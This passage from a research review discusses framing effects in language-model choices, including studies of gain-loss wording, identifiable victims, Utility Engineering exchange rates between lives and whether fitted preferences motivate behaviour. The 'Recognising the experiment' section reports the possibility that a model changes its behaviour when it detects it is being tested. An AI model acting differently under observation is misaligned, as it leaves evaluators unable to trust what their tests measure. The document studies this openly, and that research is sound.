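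The researchers then compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source. Most models also leaned towards "no". Cheung told 404 Media that people don't show this bias. Imitation of human choices therefore can't easily explain it.

In the water company's decision, a model with an omission bias should favour Option B under both wordings, because B keeps the present process. That would change how often the model chooses B overall, but it wouldn't create a framing effect. The bias would produce a framing effect only if "two more residents of the town die" made Option A seem more like a harmful act than "raises annual mortality by 2" does. That is plausible for a model whose developers trained it to avoid harm, but Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas don't test it.

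GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o changed most across Chandramouli and Gernand's topics. With cards available, both chose the sure option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak with loss wording ("400 people will die for certain"), where they chose it in 73% and 66% of runs respectively. They accepted certain losses of money, equipment and forest but were more reluctant to accept certain deaths, which hints at why their choices changed between topics.

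Post-training had less effect in other comparisons. In Raiyan's tests, two Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters favoured Rokia by similar dollar amounts before and after instruction tuning. In Ge and colleagues' tests of Olmo, training on preferred answers had no systematic effect on choices between money gambles. Developers often use this stage to try to shape a model's values, which may have little bearing on gambles for money.

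The outbreak scenario also most resembles the original disease problem. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could have been responding to the deaths or to a text they had seen many times. To separate these explanations, a researcher could write an unfamiliar problem about deaths, such as one with new numbers set in a flooded mine, and a version of the outbreak problem that threatens only machines.

### Recognising the experiment

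Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested recognition directly by telling a model which experiment it was in. The model was gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, while others presented the same problem as a routine task. Bose also compared the textbook disease problem with an invented scenario that had the same structure. The table gives the framing effect in percentage points, based on about 160 answers to each version.

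| Prompt | Textbook problem | Invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 2 | 2 |
| Names the experiment | 62 | 79 |

When the prompt used the textbook problem and named the experiment, the model chose the sure option 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. Memorising the published percentages can't explain why the effect was larger in the invented scenario (79 percentage points, against 62). Bose suggests that the model may have learned the general pattern expected in framing experiments, or that it changes its behaviour when it detects that it is being tested. Because there was only one scenario of each kind, the difference may also depend on details of the two texts.

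The name of the experiment may act as an instruction to produce the expected effect. Adding one sentence that described the model as sceptical and independent-minded reversed the named effect, to −32 and −46 points, which supports this explanation. In a test of conformity, naming the experiment raised the share of answers that followed a group's obvious mistake from 0% to 83%, and the model sometimes gave the correct answer before switching to the group's. But naming a study of sunk costs produced no tendency to continue a failing project, so gpt-oss-120B doesn't produce every effect that a prompt names. Bose proposes giving the wrong name, such as "anchoring" for a framing problem, to see whether the model follows the name or the task.

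The near-zero effect in the routine version may reflect saturation, since the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings.

Recognition might also occur without a label. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a choice and probabilities instead of written text. They used the original framing problem and an edited version, with 250 responses for each combination of wording and option order. Loss wording raised the average probability of the risky option by 34 points in the original problem and lowered it by 11 points in the edited version.

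Jev's choices hardly changed with the wording, even when its reported confidence did. It chose the sure option in all 500 responses to the original problem with gain wording, in 485 of 500 with loss wording, and in all 1,000 responses to the edited problem. The reported confidence values imply that the risky option's probability in the original problem rose from about 5% with gain wording to 40% with loss wording, a shift of roughly 2.5 log-odds. This is slightly more than the shift among the students in 1981, but the choice changed in only 3% of responses because the probability usually stayed below one half.

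Familiarity could explain why the human pattern appears only in the original disease problem. Jev also solved a famous probability problem correctly in all 500 responses and failed an edited version in all 500. If Jev has learned both problems, it would answer the probability problem correctly but show the human pattern on the disease problem, because published discussions of the first explain the right answer, while discussions of the second mostly report how people reverse their choices. But Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more versions of the probability problem, and Jev answered 11 of them correctly every time and nine incorrectly every time. Results vary so much between versions that one edited framing problem can't establish that Jev recognized the original. Familiarity also doesn't explain why the framing effect reversed instead of disappearing.

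A framing effect clearly doesn't depend on naming the experiment, since all six models in the card study showed one without it. They could still have recognised the problem, because all four scenarios use the original numbers, so even the wildfire scenario might remind a model of the disease problem. If the effect disappeared when the numbers were changed to 840 hectares threatened and 280 kept by the sure option, recognition would be a much more likely explanation than associations with "saved" and "lost".

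### Reasoning about gambles and about a child

Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models resist gain-loss framing. But in Raiyan's donation experiments, telling models to think about the situation and the gift's impact raised the identifiable victim effect from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. If reasoning makes a model less sensitive to irrelevant features of a description, that instruction should have lowered the effect.

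Ge and colleagues compared models with different training, while Raiyan gave the same models different instructions. Ge and colleagues also tried instructions, and found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the payoff-maximising choices, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Instructing a model to reason evidently doesn't have the same effect as training it to reason.

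Models with reasoning training also differed in how they responded to Rokia. DeepSeek-R1 gave less after the letter about her, a child, than after the letter with statistics, while gpt-oss-120B gave $1.60 more. Yet gpt-oss-120B showed only a 2-point gain-loss effect when Bose did not name the experiment. The comparison is rough because gpt-oss-120B's donation estimates were unstable and the letters contained different facts, but it suggests that a model can be insensitive to gain-loss wording and still be strongly affected by a description of a child.

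The tasks also differ in whether reasoning can settle them. One side of a money gamble usually has a higher expected payoff, so working through the numbers leads to an answer that doesn't depend on the description. No calculation determines how much of $5 to give away, so the model has to decide what matters, and it may take that from the most detailed part of the prompt. Raiyan's instruction to think about lives saved per dollar supplied a criterion, and the gap between Rokia and the statistics disappeared.

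An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by presenting the same decisions in both abstract and human-salient wording. The scenarios would be unfamiliar and use new numbers. Each would keep the same facts in both wordings and appear with the options in both orders. One option would save more lives on average in half of the scenarios, and the options would tie in the rest. The researcher would give every scenario to the conversational and reasoning versions of the same base model, and again to the conversational version with an instruction to think first.

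| If reasoning training... | When one option saves more lives | When the options tie |
|---|---|---|
| Protects against wording in general | Both framing effects shrink | Both framing effects shrink |
| Helps only when a calculation gives an answer | Both framing effects shrink | Neither changes much |
| Makes a model build on vivid details | The effect of human-salient wording grows or stays the same | The effect of human-salient wording grows |

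If the instruction to think first increased the effect of human-salient wording while reasoning training reduced it, the difference between prompting and training would explain the apparent conflict. If neither changed the effect when both wordings gave the same facts, Raiyan's increase probably came from the extra facts in Rokia's letter. A researcher would need about 800 independent answers for each combination of model version and wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the framing effect between two versions of a model.

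## What a frame-dependent choice says about a model's values

Whatever its cause, sensitivity to wording is a problem for anyone who uses a model's choices to measure its values. Suppose a model picks the cheaper treatment process when annual mortality rises by 2, but rejects it when two more residents of the town die. It's hard to say whether this model values $3 million more than two lives. The argument that its choices can't settle the matter has three premises:

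1. A preference ranks outcomes, whatever words describe them.
2. The two descriptions state the same outcome.
3. The model chooses differently under the two descriptions.

The two choices therefore don't both reflect a single preference over outcomes. One of them still might, if the other wording misled the model, but this argument doesn't show which. The model may also have no preference between the outcomes.

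### Can a preference depend on a description?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that rational preferences can depend on how options are described. One of his examples in *Frame It Again* (2020) is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical, and thinks they can be rational because each description engages values that bear on the act.

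One reply is that Agamemnon has a reason to sacrifice his daughter and a reason not to, rather than two conflicting preferences. Once he decides which reason is stronger, he has one preference, which shouldn't change when someone redescribes the act.

Another reply includes the description in the outcome. If killing his daughter out of obedience differs morally from murdering her, Agamemnon faces two outcomes and can rank them separately. This keeps the first premise but gives up the second. It also has a serious drawback, because if every new description creates a new outcome, no pattern of choices can be inconsistent.

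Even if Bermúdez is right, his defence doesn't cover most experiments on language models. It depends on Agamemnon knowing that both descriptions fit one act, whereas these experiments present each wording in a separate conversation, so the model can't weigh them as two views of the same plan. A researcher could get closer to Agamemnon's case by showing the model both wordings, explaining that they describe one plan and asking for a single decision. That decision would be a better candidate for the model's considered preference than either of the separate ones, although the order of the wordings might affect it.

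The second premise fails more often in practice. Most rewrites change some minor fact, and even an exact match can leak the writer's opinion.

Because models answer with probabilities, the third premise should be about choice probabilities rather than majority choices. A model's majority choice can reverse after a tiny shift in probability or stay the same after a large one. If the model had a fixed preference with random noise, its choice probabilities would be the same under both wordings. An indifferent model could also answer differently under the two wordings without contradiction, but a slightly larger saving would test for indifference, as an extra $100 would in a choice between money and a car.

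### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known claims about models' values come from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated this figure in several steps and never asked GPT-4o to make the trade directly.

First, they showed the model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries being saved from terminal illness, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers over both orders, then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ:

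P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the standardised gap into a probability. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.4, and each has a standard deviation of 0.6, the model should pick the first 76% of the time.

Next, for each country, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves give equal utility. If the curves have the same slope a, the rate is e^((gap in b)/a). With a gap of 2.3, about ten lives in one country equal one in the other if the slope is 1, and about 100 equal one if the slope is 0.5. A model can therefore have an extreme exchange rate because it responds weakly to the number of lives, even if its preference between countries is modest.

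Of the 11 countries compared, GPT-4o valued lives in Nigeria most and lives in the United States least. Mazeika and colleagues also concluded that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They describe such preferences as morally concerning biases and note that the model may deny them if asked directly.

### Spelling out the alternative

The independent tester who offered GPT-4o-mini $30 or a life also reran the exchange-rate experiments. The original prompt might offer 600 Christians saved from terminal illness as Option A and 500 Muslims saved as Option B. It doesn't say what happens to the Muslims under Option A. The tester added this, so that Option A became 600 Christians saved and 500 Muslims dead, and Option B the reverse. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one:

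| Exchange rate | Original prompt | Both groups' fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed size. The tester doubted that 1.4 could be told apart from 1, given the noise.

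If the model had read the original prompt as a choice between two rescues, the added text should not have changed its exchange rate between the two groups. The original options differ by v(C) − v(M), where v(C) is the value of saving the Christians and v(M) is the value of saving the Muslims. If a death counts as much against an option as a rescue counts for it, the rewritten options differ by [v(C) − v(M)] − [v(M) − v(C)], which is twice as much. Doubling the difference can make the model more decisive, but the two options still balance at the same numbers of people.

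One of the researchers on the original experiments replied that they had deliberately asked about states of the world implied by a piece of news, compared with an assumed baseline, and that the options weren't meant to exclude each other. A prompt that makes them exclusive describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't match. The researcher also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that further results would show exchange rates much closer to 1 when a model reasons first.

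On this reply, the second premise is false, so GPT-4o hasn't been shown to be inconsistent. But the reply also weakens the original claim, because the value of hearing that some Americans have been saved differs from the value of an American life. In the tester's example, news that an American has recovered from malaria is also news that an American caught it, which is rare and worrying, while a Nigerian case is less surprising. A model could therefore respond much more warmly to news of a Nigerian's recovery without valuing Nigerians more.

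The researcher answered that the actual prompts carry no such implication, because terminal illness exists everywhere, and that a version with the words "who would otherwise die" made it clear enough that only one group would be saved. This answers the objection about malaria reasonably well. But if the model already understood that only one group would be saved, it's hard to explain why stating it reduced the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. The researchers can defend the measurement as being about news or about lives, but "ten American lives for one Japanese life" is too strong on either reading.

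The claim that GPT-4o is selfish has a similar weakness. In a smaller test by the same person, GPT-4o-mini valued years of healthy life most when they went to "you". It valued them less when they went to "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and less again for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture". The model may not have taken "you" to mean an AI system.

### The same people under two names

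Pirate Wires (2025) published a repeat of the exchange-rate experiment on models current in October 2025, with new categories for race, sex and immigration status. The results differed widely between models. GPT-5 valued white lives about a twentieth as much as other lives, while Grok 4 Fast valued lives almost equally across race and sex.

The immigration categories happen to test framing, because "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" are largely the same people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked undocumented immigrants first, valuing them more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans, and ranked illegal aliens second from last. It therefore valued largely the same people more than 40 times as highly under the first name as under the second. The published ratios for GPT-5 imply a factor of about 11.

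Someone who writes "illegal aliens" probably has different politics from someone who writes "undocumented immigrants", so the models could be responding to the apparent speaker. That would explain the gap, and neither number would then be a good measure of how much the model values the people. The repetition is good evidence that models after GPT-4o also show large exchange rates, but it gives little reason to believe any particular rate.

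### Coherence within one wording

The choices are consistent with one another, which gives Mazeika and colleagues a serious reason to treat them as more than noise. Their fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs not used in the fit, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, the chance of a preference cycle (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) was below 1%.

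These tests show that a model has an orderly ranking under one prompt, but not that it has the same ranking under another. A model might rank three policies in one order when it reads about them in abstract units and in the reverse order when it reads about the people affected. Each ranking would be complete and free of cycles, and a utility function would fit each perfectly. A researcher would find the contradiction only by using choices made under one wording to predict choices made under the other.

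Mazeika and colleagues did check some changes of presentation. They reworded the question, translated the prompts into six other languages, changed punctuation and option labels, and placed the question after long software engineering logs. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. However, a high correlation can hide a large change in exchange rates, as these invented utilities show:

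| Outcome | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Save 10 people in country X | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Save 1,000 people in country X | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Save 10 people in country Y | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Save 1,000 people in country Y | 9.2 | 7.4 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.94, even though one life in Y is worth ten in X under the first wording and only 1.6 under the second. The correlation is high because saving 1,000 people scores far higher than saving ten under both wordings. Outcomes in the main experiments ranged from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so agreement on the obvious comparisons could raise the correlation further.

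Most of these checks also changed the question or its surroundings but left the content of the options the same. None replaced an abstract description of an outcome with one that mentions the people affected.

### When preferred outcomes become prizes

Even if a model made the same choices across wordings, it might not act on them outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues tested this partly by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows agreement between two ways of asking, but the fire was hypothetical, and a model could probably recognize that.

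Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models the outcomes as prizes. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, covering human lives by religion, human lives by nationality, animal lives by species, and US policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and the worst of the 28 fits reached 88.9%.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome. In one version of each prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing the prizes, in both orders. The same setup tested other changes to the prompt:

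| Prompt compared with its control | Share of comparisons won | Model-task pairs with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility prize, against a low-utility one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Added appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 95% interval for the prize effect runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which rules out an average advantage of more than about four points. The prizes didn't change measurable features of the text either. The appeal for effort made most kinds of entry longer and improved specific qualities such as the depth of an essay's argument. So the models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did, but a preferred prize didn't produce better writing.

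Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of preferences that motivate a model. That is convincing for writing quality, but the preferences might still influence other behaviour. A translator who cares deeply about a charity may translate equally well for every client but still favour that charity when recommending where to donate. Many of the low-ranked prizes also saved lives, so they could have been decent incentives too.

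However, when the sponsor would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated prize, even after the researchers removed refusals. Consequences in a prompt can therefore affect the quality of the work. Developers had probably trained models to oppose these harmful causes, so this may be a trained reaction to harmful requests. But it could also be an aversion to harm that does guide behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

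### Putting the frame into the utility model

A researcher can include the effect of wording in the fitted model instead of treating it as noise. In a frame-dependent random-utility model, the description gives each option a boost:

U(x, f) = μ(x) + β s(x, f) + noise

Here μ(x) is the part of the utility that stays the same under every wording, and s(x, f) is how strongly wording f draws attention to the people option x affects. Independent raters could supply this number, or it could be 0 for the abstract wording and 1 for the human-salient one. The boost β is negative when the wording stresses people whom the option harms. If the noise follows a suitable distribution, the choice between two options becomes:

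log-odds(x over y) = μ(x) − μ(y) + β (s(x, f) − s(y, f))

If a wording makes both options equally salient, the boosts cancel.

This lets an experimenter express the framing effect in dollars. Suppose a model picks the water company's Option A half the time under the abstract wording, and the human-salient wording lowers the log-odds of Option A by 0.63, so the model picks it 35% of the time. Suppose also that each doubling of the saving raises the log-odds by 0.9. Under the human-salient wording, the saving would then have to rise from $3 million to about $4.9 million a year for the model to pick Option A half the time. With two deaths a year, the model's implied value of a life is $1.5 million under the abstract wording and about $2.4 million under the human-salient one.

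The model can also be used to test whether a language model has a stable core of values. The researcher fits μ and β on some pairs of outcomes under both wordings, then predicts choices on new pairs. If one set of μ values and a single β predict these choices as well as separate utilities for each wording do, the language model has one ranking that the wording shifts in a regular way. If separate utilities do much better, there may be no common ranking. The tester's rewritten template shrank the gaps between groups without changing their order, so modeling its effect would probably require something more complicated than a constant boost.

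A wording could also add noise to the model's choices without favouring either option. If it doubled the spread of the noise, an 80% preference for an option would fall to 67%, and a 20% preference would rise to 33%. A boost to one option would move both percentages in the same direction. Testing the wording both on items where the model initially favours that option and on items where it favours the other can distinguish the two effects.

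No amount of data can show which wording reveals the model's real utilities. If the abstract wording is coded as 0, $1.5 million is the baseline and the human-salient wording adds a boost. If the human-salient wording is coded as 0, $2.4 million is the baseline and the abstract wording adds a boost in favour of the cheaper process. Both versions predict the same choices, so choosing between them requires a view about which description a decision-maker ought to respond to.

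### An error or a correction?

On one view, sensitivity to human-salient wording is an error to remove. If two towns face the same deaths for the same saving, a model should make the same decision for both, however the trade-off is worded. Otherwise a company could get the decision it wanted by writing about mortality rates instead of residents, and its opponents could do the reverse.

On the other view, the abstract wording causes the error. A model can easily treat "raises annual mortality by 2" as one more figure in a budget, while a sentence about two people who die may lead it to give the deaths the weight they should have had. Removing the sensitivity to wording could then leave a model that consistently gives the deaths too little weight.

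The results for the two names for the same immigrants favour the first view, since neither name gives a clearer picture of what it means to save someone. The results for the $30 offer seem to favour the second, because GPT-4o-mini almost always chose the life over the money once the prompt spelled out both options. But that rewrite added a missing consequence rather than making a stated one more vivid. It shows that a sparse prompt can mislead a model, which is a good reason to state every outcome. It doesn't show that vivid prose improves a decision when the prompt already includes the facts.

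A direct test would make each side of the water company's decision vivid in turn. The saving could appear as $3 million or as lower bills for the households that pay them, provided both versions stated where the money went. The table gives two invented results for the share of runs in which the model protects the residents:

| What the prompt makes vivid | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50% | 50% |
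| The deaths | 65% | 65% |
| The saving | 35% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 65% |

In Result 1, the model favours whichever side gets the more vivid description, which looks like an error. Result 2 is consistent with the model having underweighted the deaths, but a model that had learned to side with victims would produce it too. Calling the shift a correction also requires a standard for the right answer. In the earlier example, the human-salient wording brings the model into agreement with the town's regulator if the regulator values a life at $2.4 million, but out of agreement if the regulator uses $1.5 million.

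FRAGILE found no effect from vivid rewrites, so the second view has little support so far. For a model that does shift, the first view is the safer default when the model must treat many similar cases alike, because unequal treatment is wrong whatever the correct value of a life is.

The two views lead to different ways of reporting a model's values. Someone who regards sensitivity to framing as an error would average over many wordings to estimate one value, and report the framing effect separately as a measure of unreliability. That estimate would still depend on which wordings were averaged. Someone who regards the sensitivity as a correction would report the value from the fullest description and treat the abstract result as an underestimate.

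A researcher should publish the result for each wording, along with the prompts, until there is a reason to prefer one wording. For GPT-4o, that means reporting that its answers implied one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives when the prompt mentioned only the people saved, and 1.7 when it also mentioned the people who would die. For the water company's decision, it means reporting a value of $1.5 million to $2.4 million per life, depending on the wording. Both results come from answers to a questionnaire, so a separate test like Zhou and Ackerman's is needed before using them to predict what a model will do in its work.
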